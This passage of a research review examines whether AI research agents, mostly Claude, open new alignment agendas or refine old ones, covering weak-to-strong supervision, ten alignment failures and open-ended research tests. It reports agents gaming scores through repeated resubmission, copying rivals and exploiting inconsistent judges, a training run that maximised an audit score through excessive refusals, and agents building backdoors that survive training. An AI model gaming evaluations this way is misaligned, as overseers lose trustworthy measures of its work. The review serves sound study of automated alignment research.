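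Ideas in sociology and business contained new research questions more often than those in other fields, possibly because researchers in these two fields share a fairly stable set of methods, such as surveys and regressions, and often distinguish their work by what they ask. If so, an agent imitating their papers would ask new questions more often without being more exploratory. Sociology and business also had two of the three largest shortfalls in estimated impact, so their new questions don't clearly indicate better ideas.

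### Stronger models and more freedom

Four of the five models were small by 2026 standards, so the results may mostly reflect the limits of weak models. The GPT-5.4 runs are the best check on this within the study. GPT-5.4's ideas matched human papers on estimated impact but were narrower. On a second measure of breadth, the average distance from the center of a group of ideas, GPT-5.4 scored 0.303, compared with 0.319 to 0.340 for the open models and 0.362 for human papers. The GPT-5.4 sample was small and came from a single year, but it provides no evidence that a more capable model will produce a wider range of ideas by default.

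Chen, Zhao and Cohan also found the preference for ideas that connect separate work in models stronger than the small open ones, and letting a model reason for longer before answering strengthened it. With extended reasoning turned on, the share of such ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for a small Qwen model and from 52.2% to 59.1% for a larger DeepSeek model.

The five seed papers could also explain much of the narrowing, since an idea based on five abstracts will probably stay close to them. Zhong and colleagues removed that constraint. Their agents could search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers, depending on the research area, and in one condition were given only the area. They then measured idea diversity, or how widely a set of proposals ranges across different approaches, by checking how much of each proposal overlapped with similar ones. In the area of machine learning systems, human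 papers scored 85.0% and proposals from K2 Horizon, a large open model, scored 48.6%, so seed papers cannot be the whole explanation.

But when Zhong and colleagues assigned each K2 Horizon agent a topic, diversity rose to 82.8%, nearly the human level. As with Fujimura's agent, the narrowness looks more like a default than a limit on ability. However, the topics came from the existing literature in proportion to how common they were, so assigning them spread the agents across agendas that people had already opened. The agents chose the problems within each topic.

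Some of the proposals that matched no human paper might have been openings people had missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers rate 192 proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Machine proposals that shared an idea with a 2026 paper averaged 15 points out of 100 below human papers on expected success, and those that did not averaged 26 points below. Some individual proposals did well, and reviewers may be too skeptical of unfamiliar directions.

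## Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents an open alignment problem and a score to improve. The agents beat the researchers' score by a wide margin. The researchers also compared a team whose members each started from a research direction chosen by people with a team given none, which helps separate the agents' contribution from the people's.

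### The problem and its score

The problem dates from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), a paper from OpenAI's Superalignment project. Developers align chat models partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they studied the problem with existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels the training examples, and a much larger model learns from those labels.

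A larger model trained on a smaller model's labels can outperform the smaller one instead of copying its mistakes. This may be because its earlier training already gave it a good internal representation of the task, which the labels only need to bring out. On language tasks, when Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that favored confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

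These fractions are values of a measure that Burns and colleagues called "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It needs three accuracies. The weak accuracy is the small model's, the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels, and the student accuracy is what the large model achieves when it trains on the small model's labels. Then:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

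Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. A PGR near 1 means that correct labels would hardly have helped the student more, though it may still often be wrong.

Burns and colleagues opened an agenda with this paper by stating a problem that anyone with two models could work on, and other researchers took it up. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their three-step comparison as the setup that later papers adopted. Two of the 2023 authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, also worked on the Anthropic study, so the agents received their problem from people who had helped to pose it.

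Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the same distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They place the work of Wen and colleagues' agents at an early stage of automation, in which people set the targets and broad directions. As an example of a later stage, they describe agents that would come up with ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and metrics like PGR.

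### From 0.23 to 0.97

Wen and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, one of which trains the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

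Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could train models and analyze data, and all nine shared findings and code. The correct labels were kept outside the sandboxes, so an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of agent time, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

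The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were optimizing against the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, the kind of data researchers use to choose between methods. The highest of many scores on the same data usually overstates how well the method works. That kind of luck could explain a few hundredths, but hardly the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

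The agents built their best methods largely from known parts. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with an existing technique that searches without labels for a direction in the student's internal activity that corresponds to truth. The method gives more weight to training examples where this direction and the teacher agree. It then makes small random changes to the student and moves the student toward the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places.

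Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and uses Bayes' rule to correct the labels. Modeling errors in unreliable labels was already common in 2023, when Burns and colleagues listed it among the standard approaches.

The agents' ideas became more complex as scores rose early in the run, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same, so added complexity doesn't fully explain the gains. The agents refined their ideas well, and Wen and colleagues say they had expected several of the directions that worked to fail.

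### Nine directions or none

Each agent in the team that reached 0.97 started from a different research direction, which was short and deliberately vague. Clark quotes one of them in *Import AI 454*, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out, without labels, what the student already knows. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, and a third prompt suggested reweighting the data. The agents then decided for themselves what to try.

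A second team of nine agents got no directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline.

To track how the ideas converged, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution across the families. If pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, the entropy is:

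H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit is the bit. Roughly speaking, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find out which family a randomly chosen agent is working in. If nine agents are in nine different families, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the most that nine agents can reach. If seven are working on self-training and two on data filtering, it is much lower:

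H = −(7/9) log₂(7/9) − (2/9) log₂(2/9) = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 bits

If all nine are in the same family, the entropy is zero. In the experiment, the undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, while the directed team's agents stayed spread out.

Entropy measures the diversity of ideas only as well as the list of families distinguishes them. One of the eleven families was "other", so nine agents with nine unprecedented ideas could all fall into it and score zero. A team with the maximum entropy of 3.17 bits would still be working on a single problem, so high entropy here means that the agents were refining the agenda in many different ways.

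The comparison also used only one team per condition. Agents within a team read one another's findings, so an early success could lead the whole team to adopt one approach. Wen and colleagues estimated their uncertainty about entropy by resampling individual agents, which doesn't measure how much the result might change with two new teams. Chen and colleagues later found no benefit from human directions on other alignment problems, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on this comparison.

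However, some evidence from the system's development points the same way. At one stage, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and this pool was also heavily skewed toward certain approaches, such as self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, much like the machine-written proposals that participants carried out in Si and colleagues' study. Agents that had committed to such an idea kept using computing time on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved to something else.

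Telling the agents how to work did not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which an agent repeatedly proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, ran the full training and analyzed the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested hypothesis, an agent left to itself would first run a small experiment to check the hypothesis, but under the fixed workflow it had to go on to full training. Wen and colleagues did not validate these lessons at full scale, but if they hold, these agents benefited from a hint about where to start and did worse when told which steps to follow.

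### An "alien" idea

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, but they call a few "alien". Their example, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75 and is the best evidence in the study that the agents could go beyond obvious ideas.

The method decides which of the teacher's labels the student should learn from. It begins by taking an embedding of each training example from the student model, before any training. It then scores the example on four signals:

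- whether a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the embedding;
- whether the example's nearest neighbors have the same label;
- how many other examples are close by;
- whether the teacher was moderately sure of its label, ideally about 89% sure.

The student trains only on the half of the examples with the highest combined scores, balanced between the two possible answers. The idea is that a label deserves more trust if it fits patterns the student can already see. The last signal lowers an example's score when the teacher is extremely confident, on the theory that the teacher may have used a shortcut. In contrast, one of the methods the researchers had tuned by hand keeps the labels the teacher is most confident about.

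Overlap Density has a predecessor of the same name in human research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) asked which training examples make weak-to-strong learning possible. They distinguished easy patterns, which both the weak and strong models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. The most useful examples contain both, because the weak model can label them correctly using the easy pattern, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from those labels. Shin and colleagues called the share of such examples the "overlap density".

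Shin and colleagues find these examples differently from the agent. Their method first sets aside the examples the teacher is unsure about, which probably contain only hard patterns, and then searches the rest for examples with embeddings similar to those. They used it mainly to choose between sources of data, while the agent's method chooses individual examples. So the agent did more than copy a published algorithm. But the name and the idea of selecting data to suit both models were not new. The 2024 paper had been public for 16 months, and Claude may well have encountered it in training.

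How much credit the agent deserves for originality depends on how one weighs its new scoring signals against the idea it borrowed. This matters less for whether agents open new agendas, because even if nothing like Overlap Density had existed before, the agent's method would be an original answer to a question that Burns and colleagues had already asked in 2023.

### New datasets and a production model

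A method that works only on the data it was developed on is not much of an advance, even as a refinement. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' ideas from the chat task to two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

The best idea worked on both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Anthropic reported that the code score was double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. The agents had not developed these ideas against the new tasks, so the tasks were properly held-out tests, unlike the chat test set. These results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 that the agents had found something real, though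 they cover only two ideas.

In the third test, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat responses are more helpful. The best version they found improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. But Wen and colleagues' research post identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried on a production model.

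Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from Sonnet 4 was too weak, because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single word, without reasoning first. They may be right, and one failed attempt with one idea cannot settle whether the methods work at scale. But they also concluded that their agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Agents sometimes also tried to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

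### Taste, diversity and who supplied them

A common objection to automated research is that models lack research taste, or judgment about which problems and experiments are worth doing. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". They point out that an elegant statistical model of the teacher's errors might do worse in practice than simple self-distillation. Anthropic adds that agents running many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly.

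Other studies offer some evidence that diversity helps. *FML-bench* (2025) compared several agent designs on a set of machine learning research tasks. Among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better, but differences in diversity were not decisive when the models differed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on a machine learning engineering benchmark.

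But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people supplied the diversity. The undirected team had the same model, tools and number of agents, but its ideas converged. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that "the human created some diversity" and asked when machines will be able to propose their own directions effectively. The human contribution was tiny, about a phrase per agent compared with 800 hours of agent work, but it took people who knew the field to choose nine directions worth exploring. The result therefore suggests that a little human judgment helps a lot, but it doesn't show that diversity can replace that judgment.

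It is unclear whether the diversity had to come from people. A third team, given nine vague directions written by Claude, would test this. The closest existing evidence is the pool of ideas that Claude generated in advance. That pool was skewed, but it consisted of specific ideas, which also failed for other reasons. Claude might do better if someone asked it for nine directions that had to differ from one another. An expert may not need to choose the directions either, since Zhong and colleagues broadened K2 Horizon's proposals with topics drawn mechanically from the existing literature.

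A later experiment widened the search without human directions. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents at Microsoft Research that spent hours or days raising a score on a single task. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task got stuck at very different scores. On one task, the best scores from eight runs ranged from 68.3 to 100. Cai and colleagues mapped the solutions by similarity and found that each run had mostly stayed in one area, which they call an "idea basin".

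As a remedy, Cai and colleagues interrupt the agent at fixed points and start four copies, each with all the files produced so far but none of the conversation history. After a while, the copy with the highest score carries on alone. Across 13 tasks with equal computing budgets, this raised the average score from 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run to 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of four separate runs gave 0.54. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the history without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55.

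If an agent searches more widely once its earlier reasoning is gone, that reasoning must have caused part of its narrowness, rather than a lack of other ideas. This fits the explanation that refining is partly a habit. However, pushing a model to be more adventurous can make its ideas less varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, an agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder produced a much less varied set. People working without AI had the most varied ideas. Among the AI strategies, having a person pick the problem and an AI system propose the solution gave the second most varied set.

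All of these research agents were looking for methods, and they could use a score to determine which ones worked. Brute force depends on having such a score. But Burns and colleagues could not have used a score to choose which problem to pose, and the same was true of the work on mesa-optimizers in 2019. Wen and colleagues' argument about taste is plausible for choosing the next experiment, but their results do not test whether it holds for choosing the next problem.

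Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. In this study, people designed the evaluations, which took substantial effort. For the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the label from the question's difficulty. The agents still found ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without learning from the teacher, so the researchers used only the chat task for hill-climbing.

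## Claude agents on ten known alignment failures

Four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Claude agents worked on problems that humans had studied far more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a retitled version of their original report, had agents train small models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents made progress on all ten failures. For most failures they refined one well-known method, and starting them from an experienced researcher's idea made no measurable difference.

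### The failures and the score

Each failure is a specific behavior, usually measured by three to five public benchmarks. The last column of this table shows how far the agents' best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
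| Deception | States under pressure something it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
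| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 followed the loop outlined earlier. They surveyed the literature, proposed methods, tested each in a 30-minute training run and shared the scores. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and were not allowed to make a small model imitate a stronger one.

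The score begins with the share of the gap closed on each benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 40% on another and 10% on a third:

(0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.32

Raising the 80% to 90% brings the score to 0.33, but raising the 10% to 20% brings it to 0.40. An ordinary average would rise by the same amount in both cases. The geometric mean gives the agent more incentive to improve its weakest benchmark, and the score is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve.

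The sycophancy runs show this effect on the search. In one run, Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about giving honest feedback but only 1.1% on one built from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and it scored 4.5% overall. Agents that could use any training method reached 67.7% and 33.3% on the same two benchmarks and 26.4% overall, which implies only about 8% on the third. To score well, agents had to find a kind of training that also raised scores on the benchmarks that were hard to improve.

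Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. The people who chose the benchmarks therefore strongly influenced whether the agents fixed the failure or just learned to pass one test.

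### How well the fixes held up

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer than the originals in almost every comparison.

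However, the training also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These models still passed the check on general ability because, with only a few hundred questions per test, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

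Higher scores also did not always mean safer models. In the deception audits, the original model was rated 7.5 (lower is safer), a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, too few to establish that the benefits level off. Still, some of the later refining may have improved the score without improving the behavior much.

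In an early test on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could only create training data, and its score came from Petri audits covering all ten failures. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had been optimizing against the audit used for the comparison, and neither figure covers alignment problems outside the ten.

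### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of technical AI safety experience (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the research team implemented each idea and trained three models with it.

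The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It took them an average of 6.4 hours from the team's first idea. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model fees for that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw results, so they could not fix or tune it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates it. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better.

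The geometric mean also put one-shot ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Anthropic publicized that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. But the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages six single attempts. According to Chen and colleagues, two of those attempts scored 68% and 51%, so the other four must have scored at or near zero. The agents' best method in the main run scored 82%, a more modest lead over the best human attempt's 68%.

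Those two leading methods for deception were also similar. Given the same failure and benchmarks, the person and the agent refined the same published idea. Both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as targets. The person's method concentrates on prompts where the model actually gives in. The agent's method pairs prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

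### One method per failure

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, mostly using whichever approach dominated the literature on the failure they were working on, a pattern Chen and colleagues call a "method monoculture". On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

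These broad labels hide some variety. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of methods also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The agents often used it to make the model less sycophantic while it generated answers for its own later training. The methods they converged on also depended on results. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began mainly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization when it did better.

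It is harder to tell whether the convergence hurt the agents' performance. Diversity, measured as in the April experiment by the entropy of method families, averaged about half its maximum and declined slightly over a run. The score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. From this, Chen and colleagues conclude in one place that diversity and performance are unrelated, and in another that the exploratory phase of a run is the productive one. Early gains tend to be the largest in any search, so the pattern only weakly supports either conclusion.

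The literature survey probably encouraged the convergence, since it gave every agent a set of published recipes, but it may also have been useful. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the team with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and the team without one closed 20.7%. Repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than this difference, so it is only weak evidence that the survey helped.

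### Starting from a human idea

The April experiment had suggested that a few vague directions from people could keep agents from converging and help them score higher. Chen and colleagues tested stronger guidance by giving each of 30 runs one of the human proposals, with instructions to implement it faithfully, build on it, and abandon it only if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. Another 30 runs on the same failures started without a proposal. The two groups performed about the same.

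They then tried to create diversity within a team. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents shared one, and seven whose agents each had a different one. The teams with five ideas started out more diverse, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for those sharing an idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three groups were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead, though within the margin of error.

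This is better evidence than the April comparison, which had one team per condition. But the April agents got only a phrase as their direction, while these agents got a complete proposal. The August failures also have well-known remedies that agents can find in a literature survey. People's directions may matter more on a problem with less literature.

Chen and colleagues point out that both groups of agents read the same human research before they started. The experiment therefore tested whether one more human idea helps an agent that already has a survey full of them, not whether human ideas are useful at all.

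### A judge that rejects familiar ideas

To see whether the agents could be less conventional, Chen and colleagues had AI judges with web search rate how surprising each idea's core training mechanism was, from 1 to 100. A score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 61 to 80 means something most researchers would not think to try. Across the seven failures, human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33, and the agents' winning methods 36. The human ideas were somewhat more original by this measure, but none of the averages was high.

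The researchers then reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but let an agent train a model only if a judge rated its proposal above 60 for surprise. Rejected agents could try again without limit. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while human ideas for those failures scored 36 and 41.

Some of that rise is automatic, because the rule kept out anything the judge rated lower. The judges separately rated how much the winning methods differed from earlier work, and this rating is more informative because the rule did not select for it directly. It rose from 47 to 57 on sycophancy and from 47 to 69 on power seeking. However, all the judges were Claude models, and an agent with unlimited attempts may learn to make an ordinary idea sound surprising. The human figure for power seeking also comes from a single idea.

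The effect on results was mixed. The benchmark score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the more novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but it was worse on sycophancy and barely better than the original model. The benchmarks and the audit ranked the two methods in opposite order on sycophancy, so the novel method shouldn't be judged by the benchmarks alone. There was only one filtered run per failure, so some of these differences could be due to luck.

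These experiments weaken the claim that people must supply the novelty, at least for methods. Adding ideas from experienced researchers did not help, but with an automatic filter, the agents proposed methods that the judges found more novel than the human ones. This also suggests that the agents had proposed conventional methods largely by default, as they did with the narrow topics in Fujimura's development runs.

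But the judges rated only how a method trains a model. People had chosen the failures and the benchmarks, written the literature that the agents searched, and decided to demand surprising proposals. As with Overlap Density in April, even a very surprising method would have refined an existing agenda.

### When there is no benchmark

Chen and colleagues identify a limit that better methods would not remove. If an alignment failure has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve, and these failures are also the ones that most need someone to state the problem. A failure may lack a benchmark because it has only just appeared in the most advanced models, or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure.

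Turning even a known failure into a usable score takes work. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. They also had to foresee ways of raising the score without making a model safer. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, with Petri audits as the score, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check reached 21.6. The researchers had added the check on refusals in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and an agent trying only to raise the score would have had no reason to add it.

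Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to automate some of this work. A forecasting model could learn from earlier generations of AI models to predict the next generation's likely failures. Another system could build an evaluation from a few transcripts of a new failure. If the forecasting worked, it would come closer to opening agendas than anything the agents did in this study, though a forecaster trained on past failures might miss a new kind. Chen and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

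### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Agents given a score to improve may not work on the problem behind it. Chen and colleagues found attempted cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases they checked. In 26 of these, the agent tried what one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", resubmitting the same model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, had more trouble with this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026) describes three tasks the team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. The agents shared their findings and a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Partway through, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition.

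One task was to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had given up its own work to copy a competitor, and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to benefit from noise in the score.

The most open-ended task, gathering evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, went worst. AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judges were inconsistent and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring and offered a human draft to build on, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The Arcadia team acknowledges that setting the post's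 conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, because it could have suggested to the agents that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and a different number of agents ended the same way. Agents in both runs chose the same main evidence, Claude's share of code contributions to a popular evaluation tool, though nobody had suggested it. If separate runs converge this closely, more copies of an agent will probably add less variety than more human teams would. In the rerun, one agent restarted with a fresh context and began collecting data from a research forum instead of resubmitting drafts. It went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place. Cai and colleagues also found that agents searched more widely after losing their conversation history.

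The agents got their best results on a task where they reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure progress. The task was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, that would survive further training. The agents devised harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors survive. In a rerun with one fewer agent, they again built stronger tests. The Arcadia team thinks the agents did well because they could no longer pursue a higher score and were free to work on what the researchers wanted.

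That interpretation rests on one task and a rerun, and the blog post shows that agents can also do badly when the score is a poor guide. But the interpretation does support the idea that part of the tilt toward refining comes from the task. These agents could improve the measure of success when raising their score on the existing one was no longer useful. They were still refining, because the researchers had given them the problem of making a backdoor survive further training. Agents working on the ten failures couldn't refine in this way because their benchmarks were fixed.

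## Agents given an open question and no score

Every agent in the Anthropic and Arcadia Impact experiments had a score to raise. If scores keep agents refining, agents without one should explore more widely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two open research questions and no score. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent the following days on narrower ones.

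### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. By contrast, anonymous reviewers, like those who accepted an AI Scientist paper for a workshop, may have only a few hours and know little about the topic.

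Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer, delegate work to subagents and keep a research log. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. It could get feedback from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

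David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute helped set up the question about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models show. Personas matter for alignment because they affect things like how readily a model exploits flaws in its training. The question was whether researchers can break a persona into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and researchers can treat that change as a direction to add, scale or combine with others. The agent had to provide a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behavior it had not trained.

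Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto worked with the team on the other question, which concerned TabPFN and similar models. These models read a table of labeled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can fall when the new rows differ from the labeled ones, and the user gets no warning. The agent had to design an alarm that works without labels for the new rows and goes off only when accuracy has dropped, since many changes in data are harmless. The alarm also had to use a property specific to these models, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary model.

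Both questions left the method open, but the people who wrote them had already largely defined the problems. The tabular question even included an explanation of why existing detectors fall short.

### Two rejections

Africa reviewed the personas paper and Nguyen the tabular one.

| | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
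| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and ask for a more readable rewrite. The literature review impressed both reviewers, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The personas paper's highest mark was the one Africa gave it for originality, so a shortage of new ideas was not its main problem.

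That paper also contained one result that surprised Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Africa's main complaint was that the experiments were poorly motivated. The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that it seemed to have picked by hand, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of it, so a model could score well by picking up vocabulary alone.

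The reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and are coauthors of the study. Africa suggested that the agent could have based its traits on OCEAN, a framework of five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that his own team had used in *Persona Cartography* (2026). He also commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, which was partly to create a space that researchers could search for new personas, though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. The agent's instructions had not mentioned that goal.

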